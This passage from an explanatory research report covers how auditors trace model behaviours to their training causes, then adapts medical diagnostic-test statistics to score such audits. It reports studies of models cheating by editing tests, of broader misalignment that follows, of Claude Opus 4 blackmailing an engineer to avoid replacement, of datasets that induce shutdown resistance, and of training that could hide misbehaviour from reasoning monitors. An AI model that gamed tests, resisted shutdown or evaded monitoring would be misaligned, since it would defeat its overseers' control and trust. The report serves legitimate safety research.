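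Altering training examples can also have a large effect even when deleting them has little. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of OLMo 2 7B's fine-tuning data that seemed most helpful for teaching it to refuse unsafe requests. The model scored 0.84 on one safety test, where higher is safer. Deleting the chosen examples reduced the score to 0.83, no lower than deleting random ones did. Rewriting the chosen examples' responses to encourage compliance reduced it to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for rewriting random examples.

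This drop shows that the examples identified by influence functions could change refusal unusually strongly, which the deletion test alone would not have revealed. As with relabeling, the drop does not measure what the original responses contributed.

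## Reproducing a behavior from its suspected cause

Removing suspected data may leave the behavior unchanged because another cause takes over. In a controlled reproduction, researchers instead add the suspected cause to a separate model that lacks the behavior. This usually takes far less computing power than retraining the original model, and outsiders can do it without the developer's data.

A successful reproduction shows that the suspected cause can produce the behavior under the experiment's conditions, but not that it did so in the original model. Training a model on Tumblr posts might well make it mention goblins, and so might rewarding it for sounding nerdy. Even if both experiments succeeded, they would not show which cause mattered more in ChatGPT.

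The earlier formula for the effect of a set of training data helps to explain the gap. Let *D′* be the separate model's training data. A reproduction then measures

*effect of adding S = E[ b(M(D′ ∪ S)) ] − E[ b(M(D′)) ]*

This equals the effect of *S* in the original model if *D′* is the original data without *S* and the starting model and training procedure are the same. The reproduction would then be the same experiment as the removal. Real reproductions always differ from the original in some way, and some differences can reverse the result.

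### What has to match

Whether a behavior can be reproduced depends on the base model and the *dose*, meaning how much of the suspected data the model sees. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle and a file containing the test that would check their answer. The models could edit the test, so they could pass without solving the puzzle. Only two of the eight models trained on this task with RL learned to cheat.

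The researchers then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. They took the models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on these solutions, and repeated the RL. Qwen2.5-7B now cheated 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did. Someone who had tested only Llama would have wrongly concluded that the data does not lead to cheating.

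This comparison gave the models both extra fine-tuning and examples of cheating. To isolate the effect of the examples, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions each and varied only the share that cheated, from 5% to 20%. Raising the share made all three cheat earlier. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every share, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the original data.

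Whether a reproduction works also depends on the training stage and the surrounding data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. An attempt to reproduce a behavior that began in midtraining could therefore fail because a later stage included a small amount of contrary data.

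In a similar test on another model, the charter documents made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter after SFT, but only 8 points more likely after RL without written reasoning.

The details of a reproduced behavior can help distinguish between causes. In the puzzle experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had been shown examples of o4-mini cheating, and it almost always cheated by disabling the test. Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat through RL alone, and it always changed the puzzle's target number instead. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reproduction that matches the original behavior in these details is better evidence for the suspected cause than one that matches only its rate, for the same reason that "Jones Foods" was a convincing clue.

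### From cheating to broader misalignment

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's RL coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the effect as strong and consistent across the group's evaluations, which included tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. But the environments and Claude's parameters are private, so outsiders could not tell whether the result would hold for other models.

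Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They gave the models programming problems with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes but asked the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes before RL, and the prompt did not mention them. For comparison, they ran the same RL with the loopholes closed.

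The models generally learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but misalignment was inconsistent. In the version with documents, Olmo 3 7B framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of tests after training with one seed and 39% with another. It gave misaligned answers to direct questions about its goals less than 8% of the time. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat in this version. The researchers also accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the loopholes. GPT-OSS 120B then learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell.

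Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, trained five models with RL, and compared them with models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, starting at about the same point in training as the cheating.

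They also tried *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. These models still cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. So cheating alone was not enough to cause broader misalignment in this setup, and how the prompt presented the cheating also mattered. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models, so this result may not generalize either.

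Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from training data. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents portraying cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model's answers supported this view, even in debates, but after RL it was more misaligned than without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. Earlier training can thus change a cause's effect in a direction that the model's stated opinions don't predict.

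Learning to cheat can evidently cause broader misalignment in some models. An auditor who finds that a misaligned model learned to cheat in training has good reason to suspect the cheating, but would need evidence from that model to conclude that it caused the misalignment.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested their hypothesis by filtering text about AI out of the pretraining data and, separately, by adding invented documents about *misaligned* AIs, which made up about 1% of the data. On questions related to those documents, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On other questions, both models did so 40% of the time. After post-training, the model trained on the invented documents was less misaligned than the ordinary model.

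Adding the suspected cause therefore had much less effect than removing it, which had cut the rate on the other questions from 40% to 22%. The researchers' blocklist had already flagged 9.3% of the ordinary pretraining text, so an extra 1% may have taught the model little that was new.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger reproduction with the same kind of documents. OpenAI trained one model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions written by Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most of OpenAI's more realistic tests, the kind of document a model was trained on made no consistent difference.

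The two results are compatible, since OpenAI used a different base model, added the documents later in training and followed them with extensive RL. But OpenAI's experiment is stronger evidence about whether text about AI causes a commercial model's behavior, because its training was closer to that of a commercial reasoning model.

### Traits passed from teacher to student

Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini's inherited traits is easier for outsiders to test, because they can use any model as the teacher. In an open replication, researchers had teachers with an unwanted trait answer about 20,000 ordinary prompts, then fine-tuned students from other model families on the answers. Because the students and teachers came from different families, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain any transfer of the trait.

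| Trait | Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a contrived test | Gemma 4 31B (about 100%) | Nemotron 3 Super | 5% | 26% |
| Blackmail in the same test | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Not given | 0–1% |
| Denying documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government | Qwen3.5-9B (about 44%) | Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | About 35%, with China-related examples removed |

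The Nemotron result held across three seeds, with rates from 21% to 31%. The replication also confirmed one of Google DeepMind's more surprising findings. Deleting the 4% of examples that involved role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, but replacing the responses in those examples with another model's reduced it to 9%.

In the censorship test, a filter found only four China-related examples among the 20,000, so Llama must have learned to deny such facts mostly from Qwen's answers on other subjects. As with phantom transfer, nobody has identified what in those answers transmits the trait, so an auditor could correctly identify the teacher as the cause without being able to identify any responsible example.

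### Where Claude's blackmail came from

Researchers have reproduced blackmail in language models from at least two causes. A student model can learn it from a teacher model's responses, and in both open reruns of Anthropic's experiment, cheating during RL increased misbehavior on tests that included an opportunity for blackmail. Neither cause necessarily explains why Claude Opus 4, in an experiment with fictional emails, threatened to expose an engineer's affair in up to 96% of runs to avoid being replaced.

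Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's own explanation of the behavior, published that May. Safety training might have encouraged the behavior by mistake, or training for other purposes might have generalized badly. They favor the third, that safety training left a gap and the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, whereas the blackmail test let the model use tools and act alone.

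Anthropic went further on X, writing that it believed the original source of the behavior was internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

These claims have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence | Did a training run test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training did not encourage blackmail | A reduced version of post-training slightly lowered misalignment in a smaller model | Yes, on a smaller scale |
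| Safety training had a gap around tools | Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to RL produced faster improvement | Yes, with a small effect |
| The model fell back on expectations from pretraining | Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test if the AI had a name other than Claude; stories about admirable AIs reduced misalignment | Only indirectly |
| Text about evil AI was the original source | None that isolates such text | No |

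The second row comes from Kutasov and colleagues, and the reduced version of post-training comes from a shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In the strongest result from either, documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that the remedy works but, as with the fix for "Jones Foods", not good evidence of what caused the behavior.

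The experiments also leave the second possibility open. Kutasov and colleagues argue against it partly on the grounds that alignment kept improving during RL, but that RL used only environments that targeted harmlessness. The experiment could not show whether RL on coding or other skills had contributed, and the experiments on cheating make it reasonable to suspect that it had.

Testing the claim on X directly would require pretraining a model without text about evil AIs, and Anthropic reports no such run. The closest experiment is the filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues, which used a much smaller model and multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's experiment offers some evidence against the claim, because a model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs did at least as well on a blackmail test as a model trained without them. However, the model trained without the extra documents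 had presumably still read many stories about evil AIs in pretraining.

The gap in safety training is a well-supported part of the explanation, but the role of internet text is plausible and untested. Some news outlets missed this difference. Silicon Canals presented science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail, then issued a correction in October 2026.

### When a model writes its own training data

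The effect of adding or removing a cause is harder to interpret in RL, because the model writes the responses it learns from. Suppose a reward favors a response containing "goblin" at step 100. The update makes the word slightly more likely, so the model uses it more often at later steps, and the reward favors those responses too. Removing the first response changes the model's parameters and therefore every later response.

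A developer could replay the saved later responses, which would isolate the direct effect of the removed response but train the model on text it might no longer have written. Letting the model write new responses instead captures the whole effect, including the goblins in later responses. But the two runs will then also diverge by chance, which could easily hide the effect of a single response.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods can find the responses responsible for a behavior in RL. The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and were released as a toolkit called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal planted a link between two nonsense words, so that a prompt containing "frobnitz" would produce "QZXBT". The model first learned the link weakly from SFT on ten examples. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, Nautiyal made half of the responses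 eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT", so the responses that earned the bonus are the known cause.

To check that the rewarded responses were a cause, Nautiyal retrained models without them in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus had applied throughout RL. Across three seeds, the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other responses did not change the share on any seed. This is strong evidence that the rewarded responses mattered, although the lack of any change in the comparison is a little surprising, since removing any responses should alter the rest of training. With 20 prompts, the test could not detect a change smaller than 5 points. The rewarded responses were also only part of the cause. With one seed, the model retrained without them still produced "QZXBT" on about 65% of prompts,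 because SFT had already taught it the link.

The attribution methods identified the training steps containing the rewarded responses more than four times as accurately as chance. But ranking the steps only by the size of each step's parameter update, without any reference to "QZXBT", did about as well, and beat the best attribution method on two of three seeds.

The reason lies in GRPO, a common form of RL. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, here four, and GRPO gives each one an *advantage*:

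*advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If all four responses earn the same reward, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the group. A bonus given to only some of them makes the rewards differ, which produces an update. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, rather than the responses from which it learned this behavior. Among the early steps alone, none of the methods did noticeably better than guessing.

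Results for individual responses were unstable. A perfect method would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. One method based on the direction of the update scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. When Nautiyal had the second model write a new set of responses, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Analyzing only the tokens of "QZXBT" was more promising, because the update pointed in the expected direction on all three seeds. As with subliminal learning, a signal in a few tokens can disappear when a method averages over the whole response.

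Developers can sometimes avoid the problem of individual responses by testing a whole reward or grading rule instead. OpenAI did this after it discovered that it had accidentally let some graders see models' written reasoning during RL. This risked teaching models to write reasoning that pleased the graders and hid signs of misbehavior. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI reran training for one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score for how well its reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

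OpenAI's report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* is a rare published example of a developer rerunning a commercial model's training to test a suspected cause. OpenAI says it found no clear reduction in monitorability but cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. The rerun is direct evidence only for GPT-5.4 Instant, and reasoning probably matters more to how the Thinking version works.

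### Are reproductions fair tests for auditing methods?

When researchers reproduce a behavior, they know what they added, so they can check an auditing method's answer against it. The reproduction may also seem more realistic than a behavior planted just for a test. But a method's success can depend on how the behavior got into the model, even when the behavior looks the same from outside, so a method that works on the reproduction may fail on the original.

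*The model organism lottery* tested this with three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers installed each behavior in 1-billion-parameter models in seven ways. Six added training to a finished model. The seventh repeated OLMo 2's original DPO stage with some of the data altered to contain the behavior, which is closer to how a model would pick it up by accident. The researchers adjusted the training so that different versions showed the behavior about equally often.

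Four interpretability tools, including activation oracles and steering, still did much better on some versions than on others. The versions with altered DPO data were often among the hardest. Models that had learned the behavior from another model's responses were generally harder still, which is worrying because real developers use so much model-generated data. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the behavior, the tool and the base model, so there is no simple way to correct a score.

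Training can also damage a model, making it an unrealistic test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. The models still followed their rules, but they were worse at chatting than the original model, and their written reasoning no longer resembled that of the original. Teaching the same rules with DPO instead of SFT repaired much of the damage.

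The damage may have affected at least one auditing tool, the *logit lens*, which translates a model's activations into the words they point toward. The logit lens tended to recover the hidden rule better in models whose general abilities had improved most after retraining. Wang and colleagues found a similar correlation in 19 models from *The model organism lottery*. These correlations do not prove that the damage hid the behavior, but they complicate the common worry that planted behaviors are too easy to find. A crude reproduction could leave obvious traces that make a tool look better than it is, or it could impair the model and make the tool look worse.

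A fairer test would install the same behavior in several ways, at similar strength and without harming the model's other abilities, and report the range of results. Ideally, one version would follow the original model's training as closely as possible.

Even then, a reproduced cause may be only one of many that could produce the behavior. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but produce an unexpected behavior. One method repeatedly rewrote descriptions of datasets and kept those that worked best. The search found 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, an average of more than 800 for each of eight behaviors, which included resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm.

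These are not 800 separate causes, since the same search could produce many similar datasets. Some effects may also be weak, because a dataset only had to raise the behavior clearly above its usual rate to qualify. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that worked, so the total does not measure how often ordinary data would have the same effect. However, many of the datasets also affected models of different sizes and families from the small one used in the search.

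Machine learning researchers correctly predicted a side effect in only 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%. An auditor therefore shouldn't rule out a dataset because it looks harmless, or conclude that one is the cause because it looks suspicious and reproduces the behavior.

As with the malformed data in the language-switching case, a successful reproduction is weaker evidence the more often unsuspected data would also reproduce the behavior. Researchers can estimate this rate by training copies of the same model on several datasets that nobody suspects, matched to the suspected data in size and training stage.

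## Scoring an audit against an uncertain reference

Researchers score an auditing method by comparing its explanations with the best available verdicts on the true causes, but those verdicts can be wrong too. A postmortem can leave out a cause, and a reproduction can succeed with data that played no part in the original behavior. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because they often judge new tests for diseases that no existing test detects perfectly.

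### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the usual measures for diagnostic tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition who test positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. *Prevalence* is the share of people who have the condition. In the guidance's worked example, 51 of 220 people have the condition. The new test is positive for 44 of those 51, a sensitivity of 86%, and negative for 168 of the other 169, a specificity of 99%.

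Researchers can calculate a diagnostic test's sensitivity only if they know who has the condition. They determine this with a reference standard, which must not take the new test's result into account. If the comparison method is too unreliable to serve as a reference standard, the FDA recommends reporting "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. Similarly, comparing an auditing method only with a developer's postmortems measures how often the method agrees with the developer rather than its accuracy.

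The medical terms translate as follows:

| Medicine | Auditing |
|---|---|
| A patient | A pair made up of a behavior and a candidate cause |
| Having the disease | The candidate really is a cause of the behavior |
| The reference standard | The best available verdict on that pair |
| The new test | The auditing method, which either names the candidate or doesn't |
| Sensitivity | The share of real causes that the method names |
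| Specificity | The share of non-causes that it does not name |
| Prevalence | The share of pairs in which the candidate is a cause |

One such pair is Tülu 3's denial of true facts and the 250 training questions about inventions that never happened. Another pairs the same behavior with 250 randomly chosen math problems.

### How errors in the reference lower a score

Let *p* be the prevalence, *a* and *b* the method's sensitivity and specificity, and *c* and *d* the reference's. Suppose their errors are independent given the truth, so that the method is no more likely to miss a real cause when the reference misses it, and no more likely to raise a false alarm when the reference raises one.

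The reference lists a pair as causal in two situations. Either the candidate is a cause and the reference catches it, which happens in a share *p·c* of all pairs, or the candidate is not a cause and the reference is wrong, which happens in a share (1−*p*)(1−*d*). To find how often the method also names the candidate, multiply the first share by *a* and the second by 1−*b*. Dividing what the method names by everything the reference lists gives

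*apparent sensitivity = [p·a·c + (1−p)(1−b)(1−d)] / [p·c + (1−p)(1−d)]*

The same reasoning for pairs that the reference lists as non-causal gives

*apparent specificity = [(1−p)·b·d + p(1−a)(1−c)] / [(1−p)·d + p(1−c)]*

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are causal, and the method and the reference each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. That sensitivity is realistic for a reference based on retraining, since 80% is the conventional power for such an experiment.

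| | Reference: a cause | Reference: not a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Method names it | 199 (192 real causes) | 111 (48 real causes) |
| Method does not name it | 111 (48 real causes) | 579 (12 real causes) |

The method names 199 of the 310 candidates that the reference lists as causes, so its sensitivity appears to be 64% when it is actually 80%. It leaves out 579 of the other 690, so its specificity appears to be 84% when it is actually 90%. Of the 111 listed candidates that the method leaves out, 63 are not causes. Even a perfect method would appear to have a sensitivity of only 77% and a specificity of 91%.

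The distortion grows when real causes are rare. If only 5% of the pairs were causal, the reference would flag more false causes than real ones, and the same method would appear 31% sensitive. In an FDA example, positive agreement between two tests falls from 91% to 77% when the number of people without the condition quadruples, even though the tests' accuracy stays fixed.

Prevalence also affects how far a developer can trust a named cause. In the 1,000 pairs, 240 of the 310 named causes are real, or 77%. If only 1% of the pairs were causal, that share would fall to about 7%. An auditor who tests every dataset in a training pipeline could therefore get mostly false leads even with a fairly accurate method.

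### How shared errors raise it

Now suppose that the method and the reference make exactly the same errors. They never disagree, so the method's apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, although it still misses a fifth of the real causes. This is circular validation in its most extreme form. Partial overlap has a smaller effect:

| Method | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
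|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitive and 90% specific, errors independent of the reference's | 64% | 84% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with identical errors | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect | 77% | 91% |

The figures in the second row are close to the truth only because the overlap happens to raise the score about as much as errors in the reference lower it. The last two rows are more worrying, because a developer who chose between methods by score would prefer the one that copies the reference's mistakes to the one that makes no mistakes.

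Errors can overlap even if the reference and the audit share no data or tools. A cause with a large effect is easier to detect by retraining and probably easier for an auditing method to find, so both will tend to miss weak causes. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) describes the same problem in medicine, where a very sick patient who tests positive on one test is likely to test positive on others.

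If researchers know how accurate the reference is, they can try to correct the score. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three such corrections, all of which assume independent errors. For sensitivity, the correction can take this form:

*corrected sensitivity = [d × (candidates named) − (candidates named but not listed by the reference)] / [(candidates listed) − (1−d) × (all pairs)]*

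For the 1,000 pairs, this is (0.9 × 310 − 111) / (310 − 100) = 168/210, which is exactly 80%. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.25, the same formula would give 93%, and the researchers would have no sign that it was wrong. With a correlation of 0.5, it would give 106%, which they would know was wrong because it is impossible.

### When the method influences its own reference

*Incorporation bias* arises when the reference uses the result of the test being evaluated. Suppose a panel of experts decides what caused each behavior after seeing a probe's rankings. If the panel adopted the probe's answer for 30% of the pairs in the running example, the probe's apparent sensitivity would rise from 64% to 75%. The goblin case has the same weakness when used to test methods that compare high- and low-scoring responses.

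The remedy is to keep the method's output out of the reference and, ideally, to complete the reference before anyone runs the method. This is harder in auditing than in medicine because the method often suggests the candidate causes. Researchers can mark the pairs that the method suggested so that readers can see the score without them.

*Differential verification* means checking some cases against one reference and the rest against another. It is tempting in auditing because retraining takes so much computing power. For example, researchers might retrain a model to test each cause that a method names, but check all the other candidates only against the developer's postmortems.

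In the running example, the method names 240 real causes and 70 non-causes, and it misses 60 real causes. Suppose that retraining classifies all 310 named candidates correctly, but the postmortems, which are the weaker reference, mention only 20 of the 60 missed causes. Because the postmortems omit the other 40, the method appears to have found 240 of 260 causes, or 92%, when it really found 240 of 300, or 80%. If the researchers had not checked the unnamed candidates at all, they would have found no misses and reported a sensitivity of 100%.

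In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients undergo the best test. Three of them handle differential verification, where different patients get different reference tests. But these methods rely on assumptions about why some cases went unchecked. Researchers can more simply retrain for a random sample of the candidates that the method under test did not name, then estimate how many causes it missed in total.

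### Composite references and expert panels

Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests into a *composite reference* by a fixed rule. For example, they might retrain a model without the suspected data and also add that data to a separate model. They could count the data as a cause if either experiment shows an effect, or only if both do. If each experiment has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and all the errors are independent, the same auditing method gets very different scores:

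| Rule | Reference's sensitivity and specificity | Method's apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment alone | 80% and 90% | 64% and 84% |
| Either experiment is enough | 96% and 81% | 58% and 89% |
| Both must show an effect | 64% and 99% | 78% and 81% |

The method's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity is 90% throughout. Requiring both experiments gives the most accurate estimate of sensitivity but the least accurate estimate of specificity, so neither rule is best for every purpose. Requiring both also excludes overdetermined causes, because removing one of them doesn't change the behavior. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes their method look better.

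An expert panel can weigh evidence that a fixed rule would ignore, such as the tags that made the "Jones Foods" explanation convincing. But its members may share the same wrong intuitions. If five people were each right 63% of the time, like the researchers who predicted side effects for Ye and colleagues, and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 73% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the vote would be no more accurate than one member's judgment. A panel should therefore have evidence beyond how the data looks, and its members should record their verdicts separately before discussing them.

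### Resolving only the disagreements

When a new test and an older one disagree, it seems natural to bring in a better test to decide who is right. This procedure, *discrepant resolution*, has three steps:

1. Apply the new test and the imperfect reference to every case.
2. Apply a more accurate test, the resolver, only where they disagree.
3. Correct the reference in those cases and recalculate the score.

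Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticized this use of a resolver in evaluations of DNA tests for chlamydia. The procedure biases the results in the new test's favor even if the resolver is perfect, because nobody checks cases where the new test and the reference agree on a wrong answer.

The FDA's example of 220 people shows how this happens. The new test and the imperfect reference disagreed about nine people, and a perfect resolver sided with the new test on eight of them. Correcting the reference in those eight cases raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and makes the new test's sensitivity appear to be 98%. Its true sensitivity is 86%, because both tests were wrong about seven other people. Correcting the reference only where the tests disagree can never lower agreement, so even a coin flip in place of the resolver would improve the apparent agreement.

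*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* used this procedure to evaluate a laboratory's own DNA test. The test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% after a second method settled the disagreements. Some of that increase may be a genuine correction, but the procedure would have raised the figure anyway.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that the estimate can be closer to the truth either before or after resolving disagreements. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the true sensitivity is 80%. If the errors are independent, resolving every disagreement perfectly raises apparent sensitivity from 64% to 84%, which is much closer to the true value. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it raises apparent sensitivity from 82% to 92%, which is further away. If the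 errors are identical, there are no disagreements to resolve and the figure stays at 100%.

An auditor who retrained only where a method contradicted a postmortem would be using discrepant resolution. Hawkins and colleagues recommend also applying the resolver to a random sample of cases where the two tests agree. In their invented example of 3,000 specimens, the new test appears 90% sensitive against the imperfect reference. The estimate rises to 95.6% when they apply a perfect resolver to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results and weight the findings by group size. This takes 800 uses of the resolver, whereas comparing the new test directly with the resolver would take about 1,450 for the same precision. The difference would matter more if each use were a training run.

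### Latent class models

A more ambitious approach is to use a *latent class model*, which estimates everyone's error rates at once from the pattern of agreements and disagreements. The model treats the true status of each case as an unobserved, or latent, variable, and the estimates are the error rates that best explain the results.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) presents the best-known version, which applies two tests to two populations with different prevalences. Each population produces four counts: both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. The four counts must add up to the population's size, so only three are free to vary, and the two populations together give six independent numbers, or *degrees of freedom*. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. One population would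 give three numbers for five unknowns, too few to find a unique answer.

The calculation assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the two tests' errors are independent given the truth. Swapping the labels "diseased" and "healthy" fits the data equally well, so the calculation also requires outside knowledge, usually the assumption that the established test is better than guessing.

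Hui and Walter applied their model to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging but not fully independent, because those patients came from the same sanatorium study. Hui and Walter considered assuming independent errors reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example used two skin tests.

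Someone could try the same design in auditing. The two populations might be candidate causes that people found suspicious and candidates drawn at random from the training data. The two tests might be an auditing method and a reference based on retraining. But the auditing method might well be less accurate on the random candidates, because their effects are likely to be smaller, and this would violate one of the design's assumptions.

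More seriously, estimating the six unknowns uses all six numbers, which leaves no data to test whether the errors are independent. If the method and the reference made identical errors, they would agree on every pair, and the calculation would give both of them a sensitivity and specificity of 100%. A latent class model therefore does not protect against circular validation.

Pepe and Janes showed how far wrong the estimates can be, using three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true status they knew. Three tests in one population give seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. They fitted the model without the true status and then compared the results:

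| | Latent class estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the first test | 84% | 66% |
| Sensitivity of the second test | 76% | 63% |
| Sensitivity of the third test | 90% | 75% |
| False alarm rate of the first test | 13% | 40% |

Much of the agreement between the tests came from shared errors, but the model assumed it all came from the subjects' true status, so it overestimated the accuracy of every test. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the true status. With three tests, the results alone provide no evidence about whether the errors are independent.

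Newer models allow for some dependence, but researchers must choose its form. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that the wrong choice can bias the estimates and that, with only a few tests, standard checks may not identify the right one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the problem can persist with as many as ten tests. Auditors will seldom have ten separate ways to establish a cause.

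Pepe and Janes concluded that such results could not be called scientific. They softened this in the version they later published, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they ask researchers to justify their assumptions from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work. Auditors can partly meet that standard. They know that retraining counts behaviors and a probe reads activations, and they can check whether both methods used the same prompts. They know much less about whether both tend to miss the same weak or diffuse causes.

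### Where the medical analogy breaks down

Medical studies often include hundreds of patients, whereas an audit may cover only a handful of established causes. In the FDA's example, finding 44 of 51 cases gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of 74% to 93%. Finding 8 of 10 causes would give an interval of 49% to 94%. These intervals treat the cases as independent, so they probably understate the uncertainty in an audit. The FDA's calculations assume one sample per patient, but 50 pairs in an audit may all come from a single model, and one misunderstanding about its training could affect many of them.

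Causes also vary in strength. If a cause must change a behavior by at least 10 percentage points, a dataset that changes it by 9 is a non-cause, and naming it counts as a false alarm. Doctors also have to set cutoffs, but datasets pose a further problem, because one dataset's effect can disappear when another is enough to produce the behavior by itself. Researchers can handle some of these cases by listing the two datasets as one candidate and giving credit to an auditor who names either.

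The biggest difference from a medical study, which has a definite list of patients, is that nobody can list every possible cause in an audit. An auditor could blame any example, dataset, reward or combination of them. This makes specificity easy to inflate. The method in the running example raises 70 false alarms among 700 non-causes, for a specificity of 90%. Adding 6,300 absurd candidates that no method would name increases that to 99%. The FDA warns of a similar error, *spectrum bias*, in studies that include very healthy and very sick people but leave out the difficult cases in between. The candidates in an audit should therefore include plausible wrong answers, such as data on the same subject that teaches the opposite lesson. Missing a cause that nobody listed doesn't lower a method's score, so high sensitivity means only that the method found most of the listed causes.

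### Reporting a range

Nobody can know exactly how wrong the reference is, so reporting a range of scores is more honest than reporting a single one. In medicine, the FDA recommends giving results under a variety of models and assumptions. It also suggests that researchers with ambiguous test results might calculate accuracy twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. One of the correction methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed also produces upper and lower bounds.

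For an audit, the report should contain at least the following. The entries describe an invented study of 50 pairs.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as a cause | Removing the data lowers the rate of the behavior by more than 10 points, with all other data unchanged |
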